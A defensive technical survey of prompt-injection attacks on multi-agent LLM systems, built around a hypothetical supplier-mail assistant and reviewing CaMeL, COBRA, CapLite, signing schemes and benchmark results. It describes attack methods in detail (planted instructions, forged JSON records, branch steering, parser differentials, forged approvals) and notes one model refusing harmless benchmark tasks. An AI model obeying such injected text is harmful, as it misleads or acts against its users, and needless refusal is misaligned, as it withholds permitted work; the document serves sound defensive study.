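| `var_1` | `julie` | The user's request |
| `var_2` | "Halden: 6 days late (production). Halden writes: …" | The Reader's result, from Halden's email |

The Sender's planner writes a program that fetches both variables and calls `send_email`. A policy can require that the recipient come from the user's request and that supplier text go only to addresses inside the company. If Halden's note contains an instruction to send a copy elsewhere, that instruction stays inside `var_2`, which no planner reads.

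The names in `variables` need the same protection as `message`, because the Sender's planner must read them to fetch the values. If a program named a variable after an email's subject line, the planner would read Halden's words.

This request leaves the Sender almost nothing to decide, so ordinary code could replace its model. A planner is worth keeping only if users ask for emails that need more varied handling, such as sending one summary to Julie and a shorter version to everyone else on a list.

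The planted sentence still arrives in Julie's inbox as part of the quotation. If Julie has an assistant that reads her mail, it could follow the injected instruction, which now appears in an email from a colleague. Linking to the notes instead of including them in the report would avoid this.

Julie's report also shows how typed results help with planning. Before the Reader returns any results, the planner has to write the code that handles them, so it needs to know their fields. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the returned data to every tool because the original benchmarks left it out. Without CaMeL, a model can work out the structure from the output.

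### What multi-CaMeL prevented and what it cost

To test the design, the researchers adapted AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo. They divided the tools in each of its four simulated workplaces among two to four workers and added an orchestrator. The email, calendar and file tools in the office suite, for example, went to three separate workers. The split didn't make the legitimate tasks noticeably harder, with average success at 71.0% before it and 71.7% after. They then ran 949 injected cases for each model in each setting:

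| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from putting CaMeL in each agent. Multi-CaMeL stopped the remaining successful attacks, about nine out of 4,745. These all occurred on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and involved boundary laundering. In one, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites, and the orchestrator pasted a whole page, including the injection, into its instruction to the Slack worker.

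These figures probably understate the problem that multi-CaMeL solves, because AgentDojo's injections were written for a single agent and not designed to survive being passed between agents. The attack on the Notification agent was designed to pass from one agent to another, and it worked against GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5's score of 0% without any defence is therefore weak evidence that it would resist such an attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that a large competition with adaptive attackers found successful injections against every frontier model it tested.

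The cost in utility is easier to see. The researchers measured it on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which an orchestrator delegates to four workers and another model judges the outcome. After removing 29 tasks that the available data made impossible, they had 112 left:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
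| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

CaMeL itself caused an average loss of 21.6 percentage points, and the two-field rule added another 3.2. A team that already uses CaMeL therefore loses little by adding the rule. For a team that uses neither, the relevant loss is 8 points with GPT-5.5 and more than 20 with Fable 5. The researchers call the loss with the strongest models "modest", which fits the first figure better than the second.

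The losses on MultiAgentDojo's legitimate tasks were larger for most models. GPT-5.5 fell from 86.6% to 66.0%, and GPT-4.1 from 78.4% to 24.7%. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks there, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its score fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

Most failures happened because the planner had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a reference to a second file while reading the first can open it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for a second file. In other cases, a worker couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar, and the orchestrator's program continued without detecting the substitution. In the mail assistant, the software could record which supplier and dates the Reader searched, and the program could compare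 them with the task.

One of the paper's examples suggests that a completed task may not always be useful. In a multi-CaMeL run of the request for website feedback, the orchestrator's planner wrote the feedback into its program before the sites had been opened. It praised one site for its "clean design and user-friendly interface", although the page contained only a single line about its owner, her email address and an injection. The paper presents this run as a success because the messages went to the right people and the injection failed. The planner couldn't read the pages itself, but it could have asked a quarantined model to comment on them.

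All of these results come from systems without security policies. Adding policies would reduce utility further, perhaps considerably, judging by how much they reduced CaMeL's utility on the banking tasks.

### Dependencies that the interpreter misses

The rule on `message` is only as good as the interpreter's labels. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect dependencies. The following program, adapted from their example, starts with two trusted values:

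```python
on_schedule = True
urgent = True
if days_late > 5:
    on_schedule = False
if on_schedule:
    urgent = False
```

Suppose Halden is six days late. The third line depends on untrusted data, so the interpreter marks `on_schedule` as untrusted when that line changes its value. The last line never runs, so `urgent` keeps its trusted label, even though its value reveals whether Halden is more than five days late. A `message` that depended on `urgent` would pass the check.

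Multi-CaMeL extends the same interpreter, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits this flaw. The attacker can't write such a program, however, because the planner writes the program without reading any email. A missed dependency also carries only one bit, which might select between two messages the planner wrote but couldn't contain a sentence of Halden's. A one-bit leak matters more for secrets. CaMeL retries failed programs from outside the part of the system that tracks labels, and whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so enough retries could reveal all of it. Multi-CaMeL, as implemented, doesn't retry.

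A third flaw looks more serious for task objects. Garby and colleagues mention in a footnote that inserting an untrusted value into a string makes it trusted in CaMeL's interpreter. The orchestrator in the Slack attack built the Notification agent's task this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues respond to the missed branches and the retry loop, and the rule they describe would forbid such a string. A developer who builds on either system's code should still check that a call fails when its `message` contains a tool's output, whether the program inserted that output into a sentence, joined it to another string or picked it out of a list.

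### Choosing among planned branches

Control-flow integrity lets untrusted data choose among branches that the planner wrote, and some of those branches can do harm. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) use the term "branch steering" for attacks that plant data to select a harmful branch. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for many possibilities. Its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. A typical branch closes a cookie notice if there is one. The researchers put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent followed a branch already in its plan, clicked the notice and landed on the attacker's site.

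In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested how much protection a fixed plan gives. Their attacks succeeded in 67 of 74 cases against an ordinary agent and in 65 of 74 against the adapted CaMeL. The adapted version has no security policies, because the effect of a click depends on the page. A tool such as `send_email` always does the same thing, so CaMeL's policies could block many attacks of this kind in the mail assistant.

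The COBRA defence sets limits on each branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. The planner lists the sites, tools and argument values that each branch may use, and ordinary software checks every outgoing request against the current branch's list. None of 199 attacks succeeded, and the limits blocked legitimate work in 4 of 138 cases. The same team designed the attacks and the defence, so the results on other benchmarks are a useful check. On one, all 14 attacks that misused an approved site succeeded when COBRA could restrict only which sites the agent contacted. COBRA blocked all 14 when it had a list of the operations that each site offers.

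The planner's limits can also be wrong. When the researchers compared them with limits written by hand in 30 cases, 28 of the planner's were correct, one was too strict, and one let an unauthorised action through.

A task object can carry limits of this kind. Suppose the user says, "If Halden is more than five days late, order 20 crates from Northfield." The plan then has a branch that places an order, and a false date in Halden's email can trigger it. The ordering worker's task could fix the supplier as `northfield` and the quantity as 20 before the Reader opens any mail. The false date would still trigger an order, but only for the supplier and quantity the user specified. COBRA doesn't check whether a branch's condition is true. It also doesn't count how many times the agent repeats a permitted action, so the ordering tool needs its own limit of one order per request.

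A plan can also be so broad that keeping it intact gives little protection. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's planner sometimes wrote a program that had a branch for every tool and took its directions from the file. Without policies, an injection in the file could then trigger calls to any of the tools, and all of those calls would be part of the plan.

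Garby and colleagues prove a stronger property for their own system. In that system, changing the untrusted data can't change what the trusted part does, except by stopping it from finishing. This property rules out branch steering, but it would also rule out the order from Northfield unless the program contains an explicit exception.

### When the user wants the worker to obey a document

Sometimes the user wants the system to follow instructions in outside text, as in "Do what Halden asks in its latest email." The rule on `message` blocks this request because the Sender's planner would have to read the email to know what to do.

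*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) lets the user make an exception. Its trusted agent sees identifiers in place of untrusted text, much like opaque variables. If the agent needs to follow the text, it must explicitly request it as a "prompt". The software then shows the user the text, where it came from and how the agent will use it, and passes it on only if the user agrees. The user can trust a source once, always or never. "Always" is a poor choice for Halden's address, because a user who chose it after one harmless email would also authorise whatever arrives from that address later.

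The system that Garby and colleagues built instead lets the planner make the exception, by marking a particular value as one the program may trust before the planner reads anything. When the researchers removed this option, completed banking runs fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. With the option, 2 of 1,296 attacked runs failed, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Tracking where the text came from could not have distinguished the genuine bill from the false one, because both would have come from the same file.

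### Systems that are not trees

The guarantee for multi-CaMeL covers only tree-structured systems. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect it to extend to workers with several parents, as long as each new parent starts the worker with a fresh context. A worker that keeps context from earlier calls may also keep untrusted text from them, and that text would then be in its context when it plans its next task.

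The guarantee doesn't cover Microsoft's handoffs, because agents transfer work directly to one another and all receive the conversation history. It also doesn't cover systems that exchange messages through a queue or a shared folder, because the interpreter has no call between agents at which to check a `message`.

*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) describes a different design with the same limit. It labels untrusted text and keeps the label when one agent sends the text to another. In the paper's test, the software blocked the second agent's sensitive action. But when the first agent paraphrased the text and sent it along a path the software didn't control, the label was lost and the design offered no protection.

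## Checking valid objects that carry false or forged content

In the redesigned mail assistant, Halden's wording does not reach the orchestrator's planner or the Sender's. The few values that do reach them can still be false, and a worker can report an approval that nobody gave. A schema validator accepts both, so software has to catch them by comparing the object with something outside it, such as the company's records or the user's request.

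### A false value in a closed field

Suppose Halden's delivery is already six days late, but the Reader returns this object:

```json
{
  "supplier": "halden",
  "status": "on_time",
  "days_late": 0,
  "cause": "not_given",
  "suspicious": false,
  "note": "note_1"
}
```

All the fields are valid. The code that writes the report leaves Halden off the list of late suppliers, so Julie doesn't look for another source of crates. The object contains no instruction, so a filter that searches for instructions would pass it too.

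Either Halden lied in an ordinary email and the Reader reported the lie accurately, or the email hijacked the Reader and made it report the opposite of what Halden wrote. A second worker that rereads the email might detect the hijacking but not the lie. Software can reject an object that contradicts itself, such as `on_time` next to a `days_late` of 6, but an attacker who controls all four of the Reader's fields can make them agree.

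A stronger check uses a record that neither Halden nor the Reader can write to. Suppose the company's warehouse logs every delivery. If the due date has passed and the log shows no crates from Halden, a program can override `on_time` without calling a model. Before the due date, the program has nothing to compare the claim with, so the report should attribute it, as in "Halden says it will deliver on time".

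Some designs ask several workers the same question and compare the answers. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) propose SecMAS, a rule for choosing an answer when an attacker controls some of the workers. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the answer most similar to a sufficiently large group of the others. The researchers' attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time against older ways of combining answers, while SecMAS withstood every attack they tried.

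SecMAS relies on most workers being honest, which suits a system that includes one dishonest worker from an outside company. It suits the mail assistant less, because five Readers that run the same model on the same email would probably fall for the same injection. Even if none of them did, all five would still repeat Halden's lie. The median that Jacob and colleagues used in their shopping agent worked better because each review had a different author.

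A worker's statements about its own actions are easier to check than a supplier's statements about a kiln. In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) describes a protocol in which an agent that says "the tests passed" must attach evidence. The agent's tool calls go through a separate service, which records them in a log the agent can't write to. The receiver checks the attached records and marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed, and it never marks a claim as proven if the only support is the agent's report.

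On a benchmark of 926 messages, 712 of which contained lies, PCM accepted 10 of the lies, while receivers using plain A2A messages accepted all 712. PCM delivered another 76 with a warning that the claim was unproven, which protects a receiver only if it acts on the warning. The 10 accepted lies cited real but outdated records of tests that had passed before someone changed the code and made them fail. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark, so the result mainly confirms that the software follows its own rules. In the mail assistant, such a log could prove that the Reader opened Halden's latest email, but not that it understood the email or that Halden told the truth.

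### Text that imitates the structure around it

If the orchestrator's model still received the original free-text `note`, Halden could write a note that looks like the end of its own record followed by a new record in which Northfield reports a 40-day delay. A JSON parser would treat the whole note as one string, but the orchestrator's model might read it as two records.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of attack. When software puts text into a JSON string, it adds a backslash before any quotation mark in the text so that a parser won't read it as the end of the string. Models often read it that way anyway. Characters that no JSON parser would accept as boundaries fooled GPT-5.2 almost as often.

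The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, by asking questions such as who wrote the first comment in a set of records. With no defence, the forged data appeared in the answer in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks on JSON and 33.3% to 100% of attacks on simplified web pages. A forgery that imitated a complete record worked much better than one that added a few loose fields, which succeeded at most 20% of the time.

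With this attack, the agent continues to do what the user asked but uses the attacker's data. Training against injected instructions therefore doesn't help much. In a version of AgentDojo run with GPT-5.2, injected instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time with no added defence, while forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time. Choi and colleagues then tried several defences against 108 attacks with forged data:

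| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for injected instructions in the input | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Has a model check that actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Has one agent plan and others carry out the steps | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds unpredictable characters to each field's name | 28.7% |
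| CaMeL without policies | Hides untrusted data from the planner | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with policies | Also checks where each value came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against a policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | Also tracks indirect dependencies | 0% |

Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 108 attacks, because none contained the kind of instruction it detects. Hiding the text from CaMeL's planner helped only partly, because the quarantined model misread the forged records and returned the attacker's values. CaMeL's policies should have caught those values, but a bug removed the "untrusted" label when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's output. Strict mode stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence.

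Random field names reduce task completion much less, with 83.3% of tasks still completed. The software might rename `days_late` to `days_late_q7m2` for one request and tell the model to trust only fields with that ending. When the model had to find a specific value in JSON, this reduced successful attacks to 3% or less. It worked less well in the agent test because some attacks added a false entry to a list, such as an extra payment in an account history. The agent included the entry in its total without checking the field names.

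Removing quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted text also reduced attack success on JSON to 3% or less. However, the models needed some of these characters to read web addresses and file paths, and their accuracy without an attack fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

The attack also worked on released products. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran an attacker's command after mistaking a GitHub comment for advice from the project's maintainer. The agents asked the user for approval first, but the explanation they displayed was based on the same mistake. An approval screen should therefore show the name of the comment's author as the software recorded it, rather than rely on the model's account.

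The Reader's redesigned result cannot hold a forged record. The Reader still reads the raw email, and Halden could imitate a second email from Northfield within it. But because the software fills in the `supplier` field, the forgery could affect only what the system records about Halden.

### A string that the next model treats as a command

An injected instruction doesn't have to imitate JSON, as the planted sentence in the original `note` showed.

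*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses "trust inheritance" to mean that one stage of a system accepts an earlier stage's output without independently checking it. The paper describes 41 ways a model's interpretation of text can come to act as an instruction as it moves through a system. They come mostly from tests in August and September 2025 on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a DeepSeek model and a small local model. In some tests, a model answered with something close to an implementation even though the input contained no explicit command.

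Schwarz didn't connect any model to tools, so these tests show that models may treat text as a request but don't measure how often harm would follow. Schwarz recommends treating decoded or transformed text as untrusted until a separate check reclassifies it, and checking it again before it can affect a plan, a tool call or stored memory. For example, if the Reader translates a German email, the English version should keep the original's label. In the redesigned mail assistant, closed types and opaque variables already keep such text from the orchestrator's model.

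### Two programs that read the same call differently

Even when a program checks a call correctly, the tool may run a different one. Several programs can parse the same JSON text between the model and the tool, and parsers differently resolve some unusual cases that the JSON standard leaves open. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, show how an attacker can write one message that the checker and the tool interpret differently. In one demonstration, the checker approved cancelling the user's own flight reservation, but the tool cancelled another customer's. The audit log recorded the approved version.

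In a comparison of 17 parser and validator setups, most pairs gave different results for some inputs. The clearest danger is an attacker who can alter messages in transit, such as the operator of a compromised gateway. An attacker who controls only what a model reads has fewer options. The ten models tested didn't write the ambiguous forms into the tool call itself, but they copied them into string arguments that contained further JSON.

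The remedy is to parse each call once, including any JSON inside its strings, and keep only the fields in the approved schema. The program then gives the tool the resulting object instead of the original text, so the tool doesn't parse that text again. If the object crosses a network, the software seals it so the receiver can detect changes. This method stopped every attack the researchers built and all 7,412 of their crafted inputs. Checking the call once but forwarding the original text failed against an attacker who knew about the defence.

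### An approval that nobody gave

Suppose the company adds an Approver, a worker that must agree before the Sender writes to anyone outside the company. Its result needs only one closed field, `approved`, but a hijacked Approver can set that field to `true`.

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of forged approvals in a system with four agents. A Supervisor, which is ordinary code, passes each task to a Researcher, a Validator and an Executor in a fixed order. The agents communicate through a shared object with typed fields. The Executor can change a small database of real email headers, so the researchers could see whether an attack had any effect. They used 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran the main tests three times with the model Gemma 4 31B.

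In one attack, the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that approved everything without calling a model. With no further checks, every unsafe action went ahead. This was true by construction, so it doesn't show how often an attacker could take over a real Validator. The purpose of the test was to see which later checks would still work. The attacker also held the secret key for signing approvals:

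| Check made by the Executor | Result |
|---|---|
| None | All unsafe actions went ahead |
| Signed approval only | All unsafe actions went ahead |
| Policy only | No unsafe action went ahead |
| Signed approval and policy | No unsafe action went ahead |

The signed approval was a token that the Executor would accept only once, for one task. It failed because anyone with the key can sign a false approval. Forging or reusing a token should be much harder without the key, but Safin and colleagues didn't test this.

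The policy worked because it allowed or blocked each action without using the Validator's answer. In the main tests, it used the same labels that the researchers used to score the results, which guaranteed a perfect score. A separate list of permitted actions and the data each could affect gave the same protection, but the researchers wrote both the list and the tasks, and the list agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks.

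In the second attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing the claim that someone had already approved the task. No unsafe action went ahead, even with the Executor's checks turned off, because the Validator flagged the claim as suspicious. But the Validator also treated legitimate work as suspicious, blocking 59.3% of safe tasks when the Executor's checks were off and 49.1% when they were on. The checks can't explain the blocking, since they run only after the Validator approves a task.

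An extra model call, named the Observer, removed claims of earlier approval before the Validator saw them. This cut the share of safe tasks blocked from 49.1% to 7.4%. The Validator, which had approved no unsafe tasks before, now approved 4.2% of them, but the policy blocked them all. The false claims were blatant, and in a separate test the Observer distinguished 60 attacked documents from 60 clean ones without error. Subtler claims would probably be harder to remove.

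The blocked tasks point to a weakness in the mail assistant's `suspicious` field. If `true` stops the whole job, Halden can keep Julie from receiving any report by including an obvious injection. The software should instead mark Halden's result as uncertain and continue with the other suppliers.

The check also needs to be in ordinary software, because some models request an action even when its approval is invalid. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave four models invalid approvals for actions such as payments. Claude Sonnet 5 never requested the action and GPT-5.4 did so in 0.8% of trials, but Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick requested it in 52.1% and 54.2%. None of the requests succeeded, because the tool checked the approval itself and rejected it.

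### What a signature proves

A digital signature shows that the holder of a key signed a message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the message is true. If Halden's email hijacks the Reader, the software will sign the Reader's false result just as it would sign a correct one.

This makes one broad claim about signing hard to explain. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports that signing messages between agents and recording where each came from reduced inter-agent injection from 31% to 2.8%. Paul and Nandy tested a system of six agents that analysed financial documents, using three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). They prepared 50 payloads for each type of attack and reported the highest success rate among the three models.

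A hijacked agent could attack another agent in four ways. It could put instructions in its answer, overwhelm the receiver with text, imitate a system message or request subtasks from agents it shouldn't use. Paul and Nandy argue that signing messages prevents all of these except overwhelming the receiver, because injecting instructions doesn't let an attacker forge a valid signature. But a hijacked agent doesn't need to forge one, since the system signs its messages.

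Signing would help if the test inserted false messages between the agents, because those messages would lack a signature. The paper doesn't say whether its attack messages went through the normal signing step. The provenance record might also have led agents to distrust some validly signed messages, but the researchers didn't test the record separately from the signatures.

The reported numbers add to the doubt. Before signing, the attack that overwhelms the receiver succeeded 28% of the time. If signing had stopped the other three attacks completely but had no effect on this one, the average success rate would have been 7%, well above the reported 2.8%. If the researchers made 50 attempts with each of the four attacks, each success would add half a percentage point to the average, so it couldn't be exactly 2.8%. They may have run more attempts than they describe.

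Signing had no effect on injections through tool outputs, which still succeeded 43% of the time. In those attacks, the hostile text reaches an agent before the agent writes anything to sign. The researchers tested the defences with fixed payloads, and they acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to a defence might do better.

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes made before signing from changes made after it. In the system it describes, an orchestrator reads a user's request and lists the requirements the final decision must meet. Software signs the list, other agents propose a decision, and a program checks the decision against the list. The researchers count a decision as unsafe if the system carries it out even though it breaks one of the user's original requirements.

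When an attacker changed the list after the orchestrator wrote it, a system using Qwen3-8B made unsafe decisions in 79.2% of runs without signatures and in none with them. Without signatures, the program ran its checks correctly but used the attacker's version of the requirements. With signatures, it detected the change and stopped, which also prevented any legitimate task from succeeding under this attack.

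The researchers then added one hostile line to the text that the orchestrator reads before it writes the list. All the lists in this table had valid signatures:

| Model | Unsafe decisions without an attack | With one hostile line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 16.7% | 97.2% |

Every unsafe decision in the last column came from a list that was already wrong when the software signed it. Chen and colleagues designed another check that refuses to sign a list if, for example, the request contains a word such as "must" that no item on the list covers. It blocked all the unsafe decisions but also refused 45.8%, 11.1% and 22.2% of legitimate requests with the three models. The researchers took some of the check's word lists from the attacks they were testing, so it would probably catch fewer attacks with different wording.

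Requiring several signatures raises the number of agents an attacker has to compromise. Zhu and colleagues call that number the authority cut and define it as:

*κ* = min |*Q*|

Here *Q* is any group of signers whose joint approval is enough, and |*Q*| is its size. If one signature is enough, *κ* is 1. If approval takes any two of three signers, *κ* is 2. These values assume that the signers are independent. Two Approvers that use the same model and read the same email may fail together, so for an injection *κ* could still be 1 in practice.

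Signing therefore protects the mail assistant against an attacker who alters its messages in transit, for example through the compromised gateway that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz describe. The Sender still needs another way to tell whether a signed request is one the user wanted.

### Checking whom an action affects

If a list of permitted actions allows the Sender to write to anyone in the address book, it also allows a message to Marco when the user asked for one to Julie. Software has to compare the recipient with the user's request to catch this error.

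Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, designed a defence that does this for small models. It gives special treatment to authority fields, which decide whom or what an action affects, such as recipients, amounts and account numbers. Fixed rules identify these fields from the descriptions of the tools, so no model writes the security policy. A request then goes through these steps:

1. A planning model reads the request but no outside data. It lists the actions that will change something, leaving a placeholder for any value it doesn't know.
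2. A second part of the system searches for information using tools that only read. It can't add to the list of actions.
3. Software extracts possible values from what the system has read, and a model chooses among them to fill each placeholder. For an authority field, the software offers only values that the request states.
4. The model may write free text, such as the body of an email.
5. Before each action, a program checks that every authority field exactly matches a value in the request. If the right value appears only in outside data, CapLite asks the user to confirm it.

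If the user says "Tell Julie which suppliers are late", the recipient `julie` passes the check, but an address from Halden's email fails. If the user says "Write to the contact named in Halden's email", the request contains no address, so the user has to confirm the one CapLite finds.

The researchers compared CapLite with four other defences, using 15 open-weight models and the injections in AgentDojo. Each of the other defences relies on the agent's model to write something that the software enforces:

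| Defence | What the model writes | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2,322 | 50.2% |
| Progent | A policy on tool calls | 676 | 40.6% |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned tool calls | 435 | 35.7% |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and a checklist of arguments | 214 | 34.9% |
| CaMeL | A program | 20 | 27.2% |
| CapLite | A list of actions with placeholders | 0 | 29.0% |

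A mistake in a policy can let an attack through, whereas a faulty CaMeL program usually fails to run. Larger models didn't solve this problem for Progent. The attack success rate rose from 3.0% with the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2% with the largest, partly because the larger models followed injected instructions more often.

Xu and colleagues also removed parts of CapLite to see which ones mattered. On eight models, removing the final check allowed 106 of 7,432 attacks to succeed. Allowing the planner to add actions after reading outside data let 53 succeed even with the check in place, because an injection could trigger a new action that used values from the user's own request. A designer therefore needs to set the list of actions in advance and also check their fields.

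This security greatly reduces utility. Even without an attack, CapLite completed 28.1% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for the undefended agent. In 43% of its failures, the small model had left a necessary action out of its plan. Requests for confirmation, which the test always counted as failures, made up only about a tenth of the total. CapLite's plans also can't contain branches, so they can't express "If Halden is more than five days late, order from Northfield". A larger model might plan better, but it would still need a different kind of plan for that request.

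CapLite doesn't check free text, dates or the final answer. Halden could therefore affect the date of a payment, but not its recipient or amount. For each model, the researchers left out 20 attacks whose only goal was to put a sentence in the final answer, because CapLite doesn't try to prevent them. A false `on_time` would get through for the same reason.

### Limiting which agents can call each other

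A designer can also list the permitted calls between agents and have software refuse all others. Jha and colleagues proposed such a defence, ControlValve, in 2025. It is based on control-flow integrity, an idea from older software security whose name Peters-Gill and colleagues also borrowed.

In the mail assistant, the fixed call graph allows only the orchestrator to call the Reader and the Sender. If a hijacked Reader tries to call the Sender directly, the software blocks the call.

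A graph made for each request can be stricter than a permanent one. "Which suppliers are late?" doesn't require an email, so the software can leave out the Sender until the user makes a request that does. In OMNI-LEAK, a graph made from the user's question about a department would have blocked the orchestrator from calling the email worker. A permanent graph would have allowed the call because other requests need it. The software would have to make the graph before any agent reads outside data.

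A permitted call can still carry false data. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) uses the term "poisoned pipeline" for a fixed sequence of agents in which each one trusts the previous one's output. The attack doesn't need to add a call to the graph. For "Tell Julie which suppliers are late", the call from the orchestrator to the Sender is in the graph whether the report is true or false.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) adds rules for a whole chain of calls. Each chain has a maximum length, and if any agent in it requires approval for an action, the chain must include evidence of that approval. The chain may use only the tools that all its agents are allowed to use:

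*T*(path) = *T*₀ ∩ *T*₁ ∩ … ∩ *T*ₖ

Here *T*₀ is the first agent's set of tools, *T*ₖ is the last agent's, and ∩ keeps only the tools that both sets contain. Like the registry rule Cai and colleagues proposed, this intersection would stop the mail assistant from sending anything, because the orchestrator has no mail tools. The designer would have to record separately which actions the orchestrator may request.

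### Checking an order before it goes out

Take again the request to order 20 crates from Northfield if Halden is more than five days late. The assistant uses a plan like CaMeL's, and the Reader reports that Halden is six days late. Before placing the order, the software could make these checks:

1. Parse the order once and use the resulting object from then on.
2. Confirm that the plan for this request includes a call to the ordering worker, and that the worker hasn't already placed an order for it.
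3. Compare the supplier and quantity with the request, which specifies `northfield` and 20.
4. Look up the original due date in the company's records and check the warehouse log for a delivery. If the crates have arrived, cancel the order.
5. If the log can't settle the question, ask the user. Show the supplier, the quantity and Halden's own words, with no explanation from a model.

Only the fourth check tests whether Halden is late. If its delivery isn't due until next week, the warehouse log can't yet show whether it's late, and the user has to decide whether to believe the email.

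## Testing whether structured messages reduce injection

A designer who has divided the mail assistant's tools, closed its fields and added checks still needs to know how much each change helps. Most experiments can't be used to work this out, because researchers tend to change the tools, the message format and the prompts together. Cheng and Tsao came closest to separating the effects in March 2026 with an ablation, an experiment that tests the parts of a defence separately and in combination.

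### Four versions of an email agent

The attacks came from a public competition that Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues describe in *LLMail-Inject* (2025). Its 839 participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant that ran on Phi-3-medium or GPT-4o mini and could send mail with a tool. The user asked the assistant to summarise recent emails or answer a question about them. In three of the four scenarios, the attacker wanted the assistant to send the word "confirmation" to a particular address. In the fourth, the attacker wanted it to send out a profit forecast from another email.

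Cheng and Tsao removed duplicates and ran 22,899 of these attacks against a single gpt-5-mini agent in OpenClaw. The attacks succeeded 649 times, or 2.83%. The researchers then ran those 649 attacks against three defended versions:

| Version | Which agent can send mail | Form of the summary | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | The one that reads the email | No set format | 649 (100%) |
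| One agent with JSON | The one that reads the email | JSON | 92 (14.18%) |
| Two agents | A separate actor | No set format | 2 (0.31%) |
| Two agents with JSON | A separate actor | JSON | 0 |

In the two-agent versions, the reader can only store a summary. The actor can fetch that summary, send mail and store a result, but it never receives the original email.

The JSON summary has fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body, and action items. An outsider writes the subject, and the reader can put any wording in the summary. The action items field looks the riskiest, because the reader fills it with things to do, and a planted request fits that description.

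A validator searched each JSON summary for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases. It logged what it found but blocked nothing, so the results measure the format without a filter. In the full version, 63.7% of the injections (about 413) leaked into the summaries, but none made the actor send an email. The leak rate is approximate because a search for fixed patterns can miss a paraphrased injection and can count a summary that quotes an injection to warn about it.

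Cheng and Tsao argue that JSON removes an injection's persuasive framing. But the actor resisted all but two attacks even when the summary had no set format, so something else must explain most of its resistance. One likely reason is that the user never asked for an email in these scenarios, so the actor had no reason to send one. The mail assistant's Sender always has an email to send, and an attacker only has to change it or add another recipient.

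### How selecting the attacks affects the result

The table's first row shows 100% because Cheng and Tsao chose only attacks that had succeeded once against the single agent. They don't report running that agent again. A model's output varies between runs, so some of the 649 attacks probably succeeded by luck and would fail if repeated.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran successful attacks from a later competition on the same models. Many failed, although attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. If half of Cheng and Tsao's attacks had worked on a rerun, JSON would have cut the success rate by a factor of 3.5 instead of the reported 7.1.

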